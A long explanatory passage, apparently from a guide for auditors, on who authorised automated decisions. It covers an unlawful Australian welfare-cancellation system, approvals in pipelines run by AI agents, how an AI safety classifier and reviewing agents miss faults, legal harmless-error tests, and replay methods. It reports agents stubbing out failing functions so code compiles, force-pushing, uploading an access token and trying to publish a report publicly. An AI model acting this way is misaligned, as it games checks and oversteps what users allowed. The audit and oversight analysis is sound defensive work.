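The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) was responsible for the policy and the computer system, while officers at Services Australia decided on penalties. DEWR saw the amendment as giving existing practice better legal support. In April 2021 Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and described a meeting as "critically important". The agencies met within days. DEWR repeated that it did not intend to change the process, and the Ombudsman found no record of further concerns from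 Services Australia.

Communication within DEWR also failed. Its policy team assumed that the lawyers understood how much of the process was automatic, and the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the amendment would do. DEWR later told the Ombudsman that the amendments "were therefore never designed to support automation of decisions". The explanatory memorandum was inconsistent too. It anticipated no change in procedure but described a new flexibility not to cancel where cancellation was not appropriate. The agencies acted as if the procedure had not changed, even though Parliament had enacted the discretion.

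The 2022 Act also required DEWR's Secretary to set rules protecting people who used its digital services, including on natural justice, transparency and freedom from bias. More than three years later, the Secretary had still made none. DEWR had worked on a draft, but postponed the work after a royal commission reported in July 2023 on Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts. DEWR wanted its rules to match the government's wider response. The Ombudsman thought it should have made the rules and revised them later if necessary.

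Both agencies had quality checks, but these did not find the missing discretion. DEWR tested new software against its business rules, which are its own instructions for how a system should behave. The Ombudsman could not confirm that DEWR also tested the software against the statute. Services Australia had a process for finding decisions that the legislation did not support, but it was unlikely to catch these cancellations because the agency assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful.

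DEWR did find other faults during the same period. Two errors had kept an estimated 1,165 people in the framework's penalty stage for too long, and the fixes for them caused a third error, which DEWR found through its regular checks in February 2024. An agency can use such checks to find software that departs from its instructions, but it won't find instructions that were not updated when the law changed unless someone compares them with the law.

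In its guidance, the Ombudsman recommends testing a system against the legislation whenever the agency modifies the system, and monitoring it continuously. Testing only after modifications would have missed the 2022 problem, because the law changed while the system stayed the same. Auditors can guard against this by recording which version of the statute each program implements and repeating the authority check whenever the statute changes.

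External lawyers advising DEWR on another matter first raised the fault in September 2023. DEWR took almost six weeks to request formal advice and received a draft in March 2024. It stopped the cancellations on 4 July 2024, almost ten months after the first warning. The final advice arrived in September, and DEWR did not brief the Ombudsman's office until 27 November. After the July pause, the system cancelled payments for another 45 people under a separate section, and DEWR did not pause those cancellations until 24 September.

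The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped in September 2023, when it knew only that there was a risk. By March 2024 the draft advice had made the problem much more certain, and the Ombudsman thought DEWR should have acted then. Because DEWR delayed, people on income support bore the consequences of its uncertainty about the law, even though a temporary pause would have been easier to reverse than four weeks without income.

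The case is harder than one where a program acts alone, because an auditor would have found nothing wrong in most of the authority check. The statute contained a power to cancel, the Secretary held it, and Services Australia's officers had delegated authority. Section 6A allowed programs to make decisions. An officer had also considered part of every case, so the records would have shown human involvement. The failure appears only at the fifth step, where the auditor asks who considered whether to cancel.

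The Ombudsman found that the welfare officers had not considered whether to cancel payments. The agencies might still have argued that an officer who knew what the system would do implicitly chose cancellation by recording the failure, since courts sometimes recognise implicit decisions. The *Pintarich* judges discussed a case in which a local council received two applications to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day, and implicitly refused one by approving the other. But that council could have chosen either application, whereas the welfare officers could not record that someone had no excuse and also keep the payment in place.

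The deeming provision, section 6A, did not solve the problem either. The Ombudsman mentions it in a footnote and still concludes that the cancellations were unlawful. This is probably because treating a cancellation as the Secretary's makes the Secretary responsible for it but does not mean that anyone considered whether it was appropriate, which the Secretary would also have had to do. Whether a program can exercise a discretion is unsettled, but the question hardly arose here because this program had no step for considering whether cancellation was appropriate.

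Deloitte's independent review of the computer system, finished in June 2025, found that the system's logic did not match the framework's policy and legislative intent. In DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025), the department's head accepted all the recommendations and undertook not to resume reductions or cancellations until the process clearly complied with the law. By then the agencies were reviewing past cancellations and compensating people.

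### Delegation schedules in private organisations

Usually no statute sets out who in a company may refuse a refund or close an account. The board or senior managers can do so in a delegation schedule, a document that lists types of decision, the staff who may take them and any financial limits. The authority check works in much the same way, with the schedule in place of the statute. The company can normally amend its schedule, but its contracts and the law on automated decisions still apply.

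Many auditors will encounter schedules that list only job titles. Suppose an insurer's schedule allows its claims manager to refuse claims of up to €20,000, and a program has been refusing them for a year. The schedule does not mention software. The auditor should not treat this omission as permission or as proof of a prohibition, because whoever wrote the schedule may never have considered automation.

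The auditor can start with what the program does. If it compares two dates to apply a rule the manager approved, such as refusing any claim for an accident after the policy expired, one can reasonably argue that she used her own authority and the program carried out her instruction. If it predicts which claims are fraudulent, it makes a judgement that the schedule gives to her. The auditor would then need evidence that someone entitled to hand over that judgement had done so.

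The auditor then needs to find out who switched the program on. An IT manager may be allowed to install software but have no authority over claims. The claims manager may have approved the installation, but the schedule may not let her pass on her authority. Emails, meeting minutes and change records can show what each person agreed to. Someone who agreed to a trial on 50 claims, for example, has not authorised the program to refuse claims for a year.

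Auditors also need to check the program's technical permissions against the schedule. If its account can refuse a claim of any size, the system isn't enforcing the €20,000 limit. A limit on each decision may also be inadequate when a program can make thousands of decisions overnight. Whoever set a €5,000 limit on payments by claims handlers probably assumed that each handler could make only so many payments in a working day.

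The insurer could fix the omission by adding a column for software:

| Decision | Who may take it | What software may do |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a claim | Claims handler, up to €5,000 | Pay up to €1,000 per claim and €50,000 a day |
| Refuse a claim | Claims manager, up to €20,000 | Refuse only if the policy had expired; send other claims to the manager |
| Suspend an account for suspected fraud | Head of risk | Suspend for up to 24 hours |

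Each entry should also name the program and the person responsible for it, and state whether the program may pass the task to another agent. If the insurer cannot show who authorised the earlier refusals, the auditor should report a gap in authority, even if none of the refused claims had merit. The new schedule would authorise the program only from the date it takes effect, so the past year's refusals would still need to be dealt with separately.

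## Automated approvals in software pipelines run by AI agents

A deployment pipeline splits the approval of each code change into several steps, and a program can now carry out every one of them. A software company therefore has to decide who may approve what at each step, and an auditor has to follow a change through the whole pipeline to find out whether anyone with authority approved its release.

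### One change from request to signature

A fictional online shop promises to delete customers' data 90 days after they close their accounts. The program that deletes the data runs every night and has become slow. On Monday morning a developer asks an AI agent to speed it up. The agent rewrites the program and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to change the shared code. A second agent reads the change and approves it. A bot finds the approval, checks that the automated tests passed, and merges the change into the shared code. That evening an automated deployment job puts the new code into use. The following Monday an engineer opens a list of the week's changes and signs it.

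The first agent made a mistake, so the new program also deletes the data of customers who have not logged in for 90 days. The developer asked for a faster program but never looked at this one, so the release was an automated decision.

| Step | Who holds the authority | What record remains | What an auditor asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent writes the change | The developer, who may propose changes and handed over the task | The pull request and each saved version of the code | The developer's request, the agent's instructions and the account it used |
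| A second agent approves it | Whoever the company's rules name as an approver, which may not include software | An approval with a time and an account name | The exact version approved, what the agent could see, and how often it rejects changes |
| A bot merges it | The person who set the conditions for merging | The merge entry and the test results | The conditions in force that day, who could alter them, and any skipped tests |
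| A deployment job releases it | The person responsible for the live service | The deployment log | Proof that the released version is the approved one |
| An engineer signs a week later | The engineer, for whatever she can still change | A signature and a time | What she opened and what she could have undone |

The second agent's authority is the most doubtful. As with the insurer's delegation schedule, whoever wrote the rule that every change needs one approval may have had only employees in mind, but the software that stores the code may accept an approval from any account with the right permission.

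The approved version and the released version can also differ. Suppose the second agent approves the change at 10:00 and the first agent adds another edit at 10:05. Unless the settings cancel the earlier approval, the bot will merge the new edit unreviewed, and the pull request will still show as approved.

### What the log has to contain

To reconstruct an approval, an auditor needs a log that shows:

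- the change's identifier and a hash of the code, meaning a short value computed from the files that changes if they do;
- the account that proposed the change, and the person or system that gave it the task;
- the account that approved the change, and the credential (the key or password) it used;
- the model and version behind each agent, and its instructions at the time;
- the material the approver could see;
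- the rule that let this approver approve this kind of change, in the version then in force;
- the result of each test, including tests that did not run;
- the times of the proposal, approval, merge and release;
- any step that someone bypassed, with their name and reason;
- the hash of the released code, and the earlier version that the company could return to.

The agents should not write this log themselves. In their customer-service tests, Cao and colleagues had to check whether agents had done what they claimed, and an approval log needs the same caution. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a separate layer between the agents and their tools that enforces the rules and produces the audit records. The design also includes checkpoints where the application pauses until a person gives permission, so the log can record a human decision before the action.

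Existing tools tend to record technical events better than who was responsible for them. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies of controls for machine-learning systems, including audit logs, records of data and model origins, and gates that block a release. They found that these controls rarely connect technical evidence to human accountability, and that few of the studies tested them in realistic working conditions. The shop's deployment log, for example, may prove which version ran on Tuesday night, while no log records who allowed an agent to approve it.

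### When two agents are one approver

Separation of duties means that nobody can both make a change and approve it. In an accounts office, the clerk who enters a supplier's bank details should not be able to release the payment. A dishonest clerk then needs an accomplice, and a second person has a chance to catch honest mistakes.

The shop's pipeline seems to follow this rule, because one account wrote the change and another approved it. The auditor has to ask what could make both agents fail together:

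- They may have the same operator. A developer who can edit the reviewing agent's instructions can tell it to approve his own changes, and he needs no accomplice.
- They may share a credential. The log then can't show which agent approved the change, and the agent that wrote it could have approved it too.
- They may run on the same model. A model that confuses inactive accounts with closed ones when it writes code may do so again when it reviews code.

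Whether two AI agents count as separate approvers depends on what the company wants the control to prevent. A dishonest developer who controls both agents can get a change approved even if their models come from different companies. Having separate teams run the agents with separate credentials protects against this, even if both agents use the same model, but they may then overlook the same bugs. An auditor can reasonably count the agents as one approver if one person could dictate both approvals. If they share only a model, the auditor needs evidence of how often they miss the same faults.

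### The chance that both reviewers miss a fault

Let m1 and m2 be the shares of faulty changes that each reviewer misses, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The probability that both miss the same faulty change is:

m1·m2 + ρ√(m1(1−m1)m2(1−m2))

This formula comes from scoring each reviewer 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both miss, so the probability that both miss is the average of that product. For independent reviewers, this is m1·m2. Otherwise, it is m1·m2 plus the covariance, which is ρ times the product of the two standard deviations. A score that equals 1 with probability m has a standard deviation of √(m(1−m)), which gives the second term.

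Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of faulty changes. Out of 1,000 faulty changes, one reviewer alone would let through 100. Together they would let through 10 if their misses were independent, but 55 if the correlation between their misses, ρ, were 0.5. The second reviewer still helps, but much less than a company would expect if it multiplied the two rates. At ρ = 1, the second reviewer catches nothing that the first one missed.

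A company can estimate ρ, the correlation between its two agents' misses, by planting known faults. If it plants 200 faults and each agent misses 20, including 11 that both miss, the joint miss rate is 5.5% and ρ is 0.5. The company can't calculate the joint rate from each agent's total alone.

Research suggests that language models' mistakes overlap. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one collection of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, when random choice would give 33%. In a second collection, of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even when they came from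 different companies, so replacing a reviewing model with a more accurate one may not make its errors more independent of those of the model it reviews.

These percentages measure how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both fail, whereas ρ depends on how often both fail on the same case. Kim and colleagues came closer to measuring ρ in another test, where 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions. For models from different companies, the correlation between their differences from the human ratings was about 0.65. Ratings of job applicants are partly a matter of opinion, though, and the correlation for code review could be quite different.

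Kim and colleagues also used models to mark other models' answers. The marking model gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. A reviewing agent could similarly approve a faulty change because it would have made the same mistake.

Adding reviewers does not necessarily solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but it was often outvoted. A pipeline that lets any one reviewer stop a change might therefore catch more faults than one that follows the majority vote, though it would also stop more good changes.

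### Approving one command at a time

Coding agents also need approval for individual commands, such as deleting a file or sending data to another computer. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked its user. In its "auto mode", a classifier model decides instead whether to allow or block each command. Anthropic has published error rates for both methods.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the requests they saw. Most of these were probably harmless, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

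The published counts also show how the two checks would have performed together. The classifier alone missed 116 dangerous commands, or 11.0%. The testers refused six of those, so the two checks together would have missed 110, or 10.4%. The testers also approved 800 commands that the classifier blocked. Their misses were almost independent of the classifier's (ρ was about 0.09), but a person who misses 86% of dangerous commands adds very little to a classifier that misses 11%.

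Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer, and they knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. The experiment is good evidence that people click through repeated requests. It is weaker evidence of how an engineer would review one important release, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

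Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Because the last group had only 52 cases, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, particularly because the classifier did not monitor file edits.

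In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had authorised the action. For example, a user might have said "clean up the PR" without mentioning a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The classifier treated the general request as permission for that specific action.

The classifier is independent of the agent it checks in one respect. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. Anthropic found that the classifier performed worse on the overstepping cases when it also received the explanations and the results of earlier commands. If a company's reviewing agent receives the author agent's reasoning, an auditor should ask whether anyone has tested the reviewing agent without it.

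### How much people still review

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer using AI. They analysed 196,212 pull requests and 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Among the 564 developers active in at least three months, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from a baseline of 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

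The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. A manager looking at these two figures might conclude that the company had doubled its output without weakening its controls, but review had changed a great deal:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
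| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times. About half of all pull requests received a human approval without any comment, both before and after. Some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say, but an auditor can't tell from the approval whether they did. Late in the period, the company also began to let some changes through on AI review and automatic approval.

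The steady rate of reversals is weak evidence that quality held up, because someone has to notice a fault before undoing it, and fewer people were reading the code. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality but acknowledge that their measures miss defects, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. They also studied only one company, which had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so other companies may see smaller gains.

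*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use received a formal review from someone other than their author, and the typical rate for those with such signs was 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, so a small group of prolific contributors probably accounts for it. Among people who operate fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so AI does not fully explain why it is low.

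He and colleagues similarly found that people in their company were no less likely to review an AI-written change than another change by the same developer in the same month. An auditor may therefore learn more by sorting changes by contributor and volume than by comparing AI code with human code.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79.0% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. To decide whether a merge like this was a breach, the auditor needs to know what the project's rules required, because the sole owner of a small project may be free to merge their own work.

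### A million lines under one engineer

Bun is a widely used tool for running and building JavaScript programs. Its creator, Sumner, describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) how he used AI agents to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. About 50 automated workflows ran over 11 days in May 2026, with up to 64 agents at a time, and the finished change added just over a million lines.

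One agent wrote each piece of code and at least two others reviewed it. The reviewers ran on the same family of model, Anthropic's Claude, but saw only the change, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. In one case they caught code that looked plausible and compiled without errors but would have freed the same memory twice.

When Sumner asked the agents to get the code to compile, some replaced the functions that caused errors with empty ones. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Approvals before and after this change were based on different instructions, so the log needs to include the reviewer's instructions as well as its verdict.

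Sumner merged the translation himself, so the merge was not an automated decision. He had monitored the workflows, read a lot of the translated code beside the original, and confirmed that the tests were really running. He treated the merge as separate from a release, and when he merged he was not yet confident enough to release the new version to users.

The reviewing agents do not count as independent approvers, because Sumner controlled their instructions as well as those of the agents that wrote the code. The best independent evidence was Bun's existing test suite, which contained over a million checks and did not depend on the language Bun was written in. The whole suite passed on every platform before he merged the code. The reviewing agents and the tests still missed 19 known regressions, things that used to work and no longer did. Several came from code that looked the same in both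 languages but behaved differently, a kind of mistake that several copies of one model might all make.

Sumner reports that his team fixed all 19 faults. Anthropic owns Bun and employs him, so he has an interest in presenting the project as a success. Users may also have found more faults since he wrote in July 2026. Still, his account gives an auditor much more to check than a signature would.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

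In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that AI-assisted changes had contributed to outages on Amazon's shopping site. The Decoder, drawing on that reporting, wrote in *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's sign-off for all AI-assisted changes.

Amazon denied this, telling Fortune (2026) that there was no such requirement, that only one of the incidents was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. In a follow-up article, Fortune (2026) relayed the newspaper's claim that an internal document had first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, and that someone had deleted the reference before the meeting for which the document was prepared. Amazon said the one AI-related incident happened because an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated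 internal wiki, and that its systems had let the engineer's error spread further than it should have.

An auditor with access could find out whether the rule existed by checking the settings that control merging. If Amazon enforced such a rule, its systems would block any AI-assisted change that lacked a senior engineer's approval, and the log would record when this restriction began.

A sign-off rule for "AI-assisted" work might not have caught the incident Amazon describes. The engineer acted on an agent's advice, so the records could show an ordinary human change. The rule depends on engineers declaring the assistance, and an auditor would have to test whether they do.

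Amazon had a separate dispute with the newspaper over a December 2025 disruption at Amazon Web Services, its cloud computing business. GeekWire reports that Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or with manual work. If Amazon is right, this would still be a defect of authority, because something had more access than it should have had. Amazon later introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

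### When approval can come after release

IT departments have long allowed approval after release for emergency changes, in which staff fix an urgent fault first and complete the review later. Suppose the shop's payment page fails at 3 a.m. The engineer on call writes a fix and releases it, because waiting for a reviewer until 9 a.m. would mean six hours without sales. This is acceptable under four conditions:

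- A rule adopted beforehand says who may release without review and what counts as an emergency.
- The review has a deadline, such as the end of the next working day.
- The reviewer neither wrote nor released the change, and can order the company to withdraw it.
- The company can roll the change back, meaning return to the previous version, and has tested that this works.

An emergency rule adopted beforehand authorizes an engineer to release a change at 3 a.m. without review, so the later review doesn't have to supply that authority. The deadline for that review limits how long an unreviewed change stays in use, and the ability to roll the change back lets the reviewer reverse it. Auditors should also count how often staff use the emergency procedure. If 40% of a company's releases are labeled emergencies, staff are probably using the label to avoid ordinary review.

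The signature on the nightly deletion program meets few of these conditions. A slow program is not an emergency, and no rule let the shop release the change without a person's approval. The engineer had no deadline, since she signs the list every Monday. She was independent of the change and could have withdrawn the code, but she could not have undone the deletions. Separate evidence is needed to show whether she really considered the change, and whether her signature could ratify the release is a legal question.

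He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes may go ahead without human review. The shop could have done this instead of reviewing every change or signing off afterwards. For example, it could have exempted corrections to the wording of its help pages and required a person's approval for any change to a program that deletes data.

### Undoing the code and undoing its effects

Suppose the engineer does read the change on Monday and spots the mistake. She can restore the old program in minutes, because the company's version control system keeps every version of the code. But the new program has already run on seven nights. The shop can recover the deleted data only if it has a backup, and restoring the whole database from last Monday would erase a week of orders, so staff would have to recover the affected accounts one at a time.

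Even code can be recovered only if someone has saved it. Early in the Bun project, agents working in the same folder ran commands that can discard unsaved work, so Sumner had to forbid those commands. Anthropic's classifier now receives information about unsaved work before it approves or blocks a command that could discard that work.

Anthropic had a model grade the harm, from 0 to 10, in coding sessions that its safety system had flagged. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0 because the user could fully reverse it. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained an action at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who uses each one.

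A disclosed secret can be even harder to deal with than deleted data, because restoring a backup doesn't help. One of Anthropic's agents uploaded an engineer's access token, which works like a password, to an internal group of computers. A company can cancel a token and issue a new one, but it can't undo what someone did with the old one in the meantime. In another case, an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the classifier blocked the attempt. If the classifier had reviewed the action afterwards, strangers might already have copied the report.

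Companies should therefore base the timing of approval on what the code will do once it runs. They can sometimes also make the effect reversible. The shop's program could hide an account's data on day 60 and delete it on day 90, which would keep the promise to customers and leave 30 days to notice a mistake. The engineer's review on Monday would then have come in time to restore every account.

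## Measuring whether a process defect changed the outcome

A pipeline that skips a required check may still suspend the right people. To find out whether the defect changed the outcome, an auditor has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the process had worked. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but auditors can sometimes estimate it by running the cases again, and courts have rules for how sure they must be about it.

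### Four legal tests

Courts in the United States, England, Australia and Germany all let some defective decisions stand because the defect made no difference. They disagree about how likely a different result must have been and who has to show it.

Under the U.S. Code (2011), federal courts reviewing agency decisions must take "due account" of "the rule of prejudicial error", but the provision does not define prejudice. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Shinseki, Secretary of Veterans Affairs v. Sanders* (2009) concerned errors in notices to people claiming veterans' benefits. A lower court had required the Department of Veterans Affairs to explain why such errors were harmless. The Supreme Court rejected this approach because the person challenging a decision in an ordinary civil case normally has to show harm, and courts should judge harm from the case record instead of applying fixed presumptions.

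*Taking "Due Account" of the APA's Prejudicial Error Rule*, a law review note, describes American courts' framework for prejudicial error as half-finished and often inconsistent. Courts occasionally shift the burden to the agency. They often choose between two tests of prejudice, one of which is based on the outcome and applies mainly to substantive errors.

In England and Wales, the test is in section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act 1981, which Parliament added in 2015. A court must refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome for the applicant would not have been "substantially different" without the error, though it can still grant one for reasons of exceptional public interest. Previously, courts could refuse a remedy on this ground only if the outcome would inevitably have been the same (Green and Rowlands, *Making a difference*, 2026).

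Section 31(2A) does not mention a burden of proof, but in practice the public authority has to supply the evidence, because only it can explain how it would have approached the case. Two Court of Appeal rulings from 2025 show how much depends on that evidence. In *Bradbury*, a national park authority approved two farm developments before it had the legally required environmental assessments. The assessments later concluded that certain planning conditions would protect a nearby river, and the authority had already imposed materially identical ones, so the court refused a remedy. In *Greenfields*, the Isle of Wight Council approved 473 houses without first publishing its agreement with the developer, so the public could not comment on the developer's financial contribution. The court could not tell whether comments would have changed the amount, so it did not refuse a remedy.

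Australian law is easier on the applicant. In the High Court of Australia's *LPDT v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2024), a tribunal had refused to restore the visa of a man with several criminal convictions. Among other errors, it found that he had reoffended after a warning about his visa, although there was no evidence of a warning. Three Federal Court appeal judges accepted that the tribunal had erred but thought the other factors against him were too strong for the errors to have changed the outcome.

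The High Court disagreed. The tribunal had weighed many factors together, and its errors had added weight to one side. A court could dismiss those errors as unimportant only by reweighing all the factors, which was the tribunal's job. In *What If*, McDonald-Norman (2024) stresses that the applicant has to show that the decision "could, not would" realistically have been different. The High Court called this threshold "not demanding or onerous". A decision with a material error can still stand if the court positively concludes that the outcome would inevitably have been the same.

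Under section 46 of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, a person cannot have a decision set aside solely because it breached rules on procedure, form or local jurisdiction if it is evident that the breach did not influence the decision. Bavaria has the same rule for its own authorities, in Gesetze Bayern's *Folgen von Verfahrens- und Formfehlern*. Because the rule covers local jurisdiction, it may protect a decision made by the wrong town's benefits office. It does not mention officials who had no power to make the decision at all.

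The same facts can lead to different answers under these tests. Suppose a recipient at the fictional agency missed an appointment and wrote that her bus had broken down. The pipeline suspended her allowance before anyone read her explanation. If the check had worked, an official would have read it the same day. According to the agency's records, officials rejected 19 of the last 20 explanations like hers, and one of those officials describes in a witness statement how they assess such claims.

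| Legal system | What the court asks | Who has to persuade it | Likely result for the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Was the error prejudicial? | Normally the challenger | She loses unless she can show why her explanation might have succeeded |
| England and Wales | Is it "highly likely" that the outcome would not have been "substantially different"? | In practice, the authority | The court may refuse a remedy |
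| Australia | Could the decision realistically have been different? | The applicant | The error is material, because one explanation in 20 succeeded |
| Germany | Is it evident that the breach did not influence the decision? | The section does not say, but doubt favours the challenger | Section 46 does not protect the suspension |

None of these tests sets a percentage, and a court would want to know about her bus as well as the other 20 explanations. An auditor who reports a defect as "immaterial" should therefore say which test they applied.

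### Running the cases again

Replay means running recorded cases again through a corrected process to see which outcomes change. It works best when the defect is in a step that software performs, such as the fictional agency's skipped check. The auditor proceeds as follows:

1. Freeze the inputs. Each file should contain what it contained when the program made its decision. A letter that arrived the next day has to come out.
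2. Freeze the version. The auditor needs the program, model, settings and rules from that day, and should first rerun some cases with the defect still in place. If the old process no longer gives the old results, something else has changed.
3. Correct one defect. If the auditor also updates the address records, nobody can tell which correction changed an outcome.
4. Rerun a random sample. The sample should come from all the affected decisions, and the test copy must not be able to send letters or stop payments.
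5. Compare the outcomes. The auditor checks each changed case by hand, in case the replay itself made a mistake.

The auditor also has to decide in advance what counts as a change in outcome. At the fictional agency, a working checker holds a suspension when it finds an unread explanation, and an official then reads the explanation. The official might still suspend the allowance that afternoon. Replay can count the suspensions the checker would have held, but not those an official would have decided against.

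Suppose the auditor replays 300 of the 12,000 suspensions and the checker holds 18 of them. That is 6%, which suggests that about 720 of all the suspensions should not have gone out when they did. A different random sample would have given a slightly different number, so the auditor should report a range. One good method is the Wilson interval:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1−p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

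p̂ is the share of the sample that changed (0.06), n is the sample size (300), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is 3.8% to 9.3%, or roughly 460 to 1,110 suspensions. If the auditor drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share.

A simpler formula, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1−p̂)/n), gives a similar range here, 3.3% to 8.7%, but it is unreliable when the sample contains few or no changes. If none of the 300 outcomes had changed, its range would be 0% to 0%, as if the auditor had checked all 12,000. The Wilson interval would run from 0% to about 1.3%, or up to about 150 affected people.

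A larger sample narrows the range, but halving its width takes about four times as many cases. With 72 changes in 1,200 cases, the share is still 6% and the interval is about 4.8% to 7.5%.

The sample also identifies only 18 of the affected people, leaving about 700 others unidentified among the 11,700 suspensions outside it. If the checker can run on its own, the agency should replay all 11,700. Sampling makes more sense when someone has to rebuild each file from old backups, or when the agency needs a quick estimate before deciding whether to stop the pipeline.

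The 6% figure is of little use to a court hearing one recipient's case, because the court must determine whether she herself had sent an explanation. If the agency's message records are complete and contain nothing from her, the skipped check could not have changed her suspension, and the defect would probably be immaterial even under the Australian test.

### When the program gives different answers

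Some programs, including many built on language models, can give different answers to the same question. If the corrected version reaches a different result on a single rerun, the defect may not be the cause, because the original version might also have reached that result if rerun. The auditor therefore has to run both versions many times on each case and compare how often each gives an adverse result.

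Even 50 runs leave a lot of uncertainty. If a program rejects a letter in 40 of them, the 95% Wilson interval for its true rejection rate is about 67% to 89%.

Suppose a language model reads recipients' letters and accepts or rejects their explanations. Because of a scanning fault, it never receives the last page. Across a set of letters, it rejects 80% without the last page and 60% with it. Call these rates p and p*. It may seem that the fault caused a quarter of the rejections, since 20 is a quarter of 80, but the two rates don't establish that. The share of adverse results due to the defect lies between:

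max(0, (p−p*)/p) and min(1, (1−p*)/p)

For p = 0.8 and p* = 0.6, this gives 25% to 50%.

The range comes from not knowing which decisions changed. Suppose the model rejects 80 of 100 letters with the fault and 60 without it. At one extreme, all 60 are among the 80, so the fault caused the other 20 rejections, or 25% of the 80. At the other extreme, the 40 letters that the model accepts when it has every page are all among the 80, so the fault caused 40 rejections, or 50%. In that case, the fault also helped 20 people whose last pages contained something that would have counted against them.

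An auditor who looks only at the totals can miss harm to individuals. If the model rejected 80% of letters both with and without the last page, the same formula would give a range of 0% to 25%. The fault might have harmed nobody, or it might have harmed 20 of every 100 people and helped another 20.

The computer scientists Jin Tian and Judea Pearl published general bounds on probabilities of causation in 2000, and the formula above is the special case in which the defect affected every decision. It depends on several assumptions:

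- Each letter would have had a definite result with the fault and a definite result without it, even though nobody can observe both on the same occasion.
- Both rates describe the same letters. Replay takes care of this by running every letter through both versions.
- The correction changes nothing except the missing page, and the result for one letter does not affect another.
- The rates are exact. If they come from a sample, the true range could be wider.

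If the auditor can also show that the fault never helped anyone, the lower figure is the exact answer. That claim would be reasonable for a fault that only deleted evidence in the recipient's favour, but it is doubtful for missing last pages, which could contain evidence for or against the recipient.

On these figures, a recipient who had to prove that the fault more likely than not caused her rejection would fail, because the share cannot exceed half. An English authority would also struggle to show that the same result was "highly likely", which Green and Rowlands describe as a high test, because it could claim at most a 75% chance. In Australia, the recipient could point to a realistic possibility of a different outcome. Her own last page would be better evidence than these percentages, because a blank page would show that the fault did her no harm.

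### Where replay fails

When nobody considered whether to make a decision, replaying the software can't show what a person would have decided. If an auditor had replayed the unlawful Australian cancellations, the software would have cancelled every payment again, because it had no step for considering whether to cancel. The auditor could add a language model to make that choice, but the replay would then measure how the model chooses.

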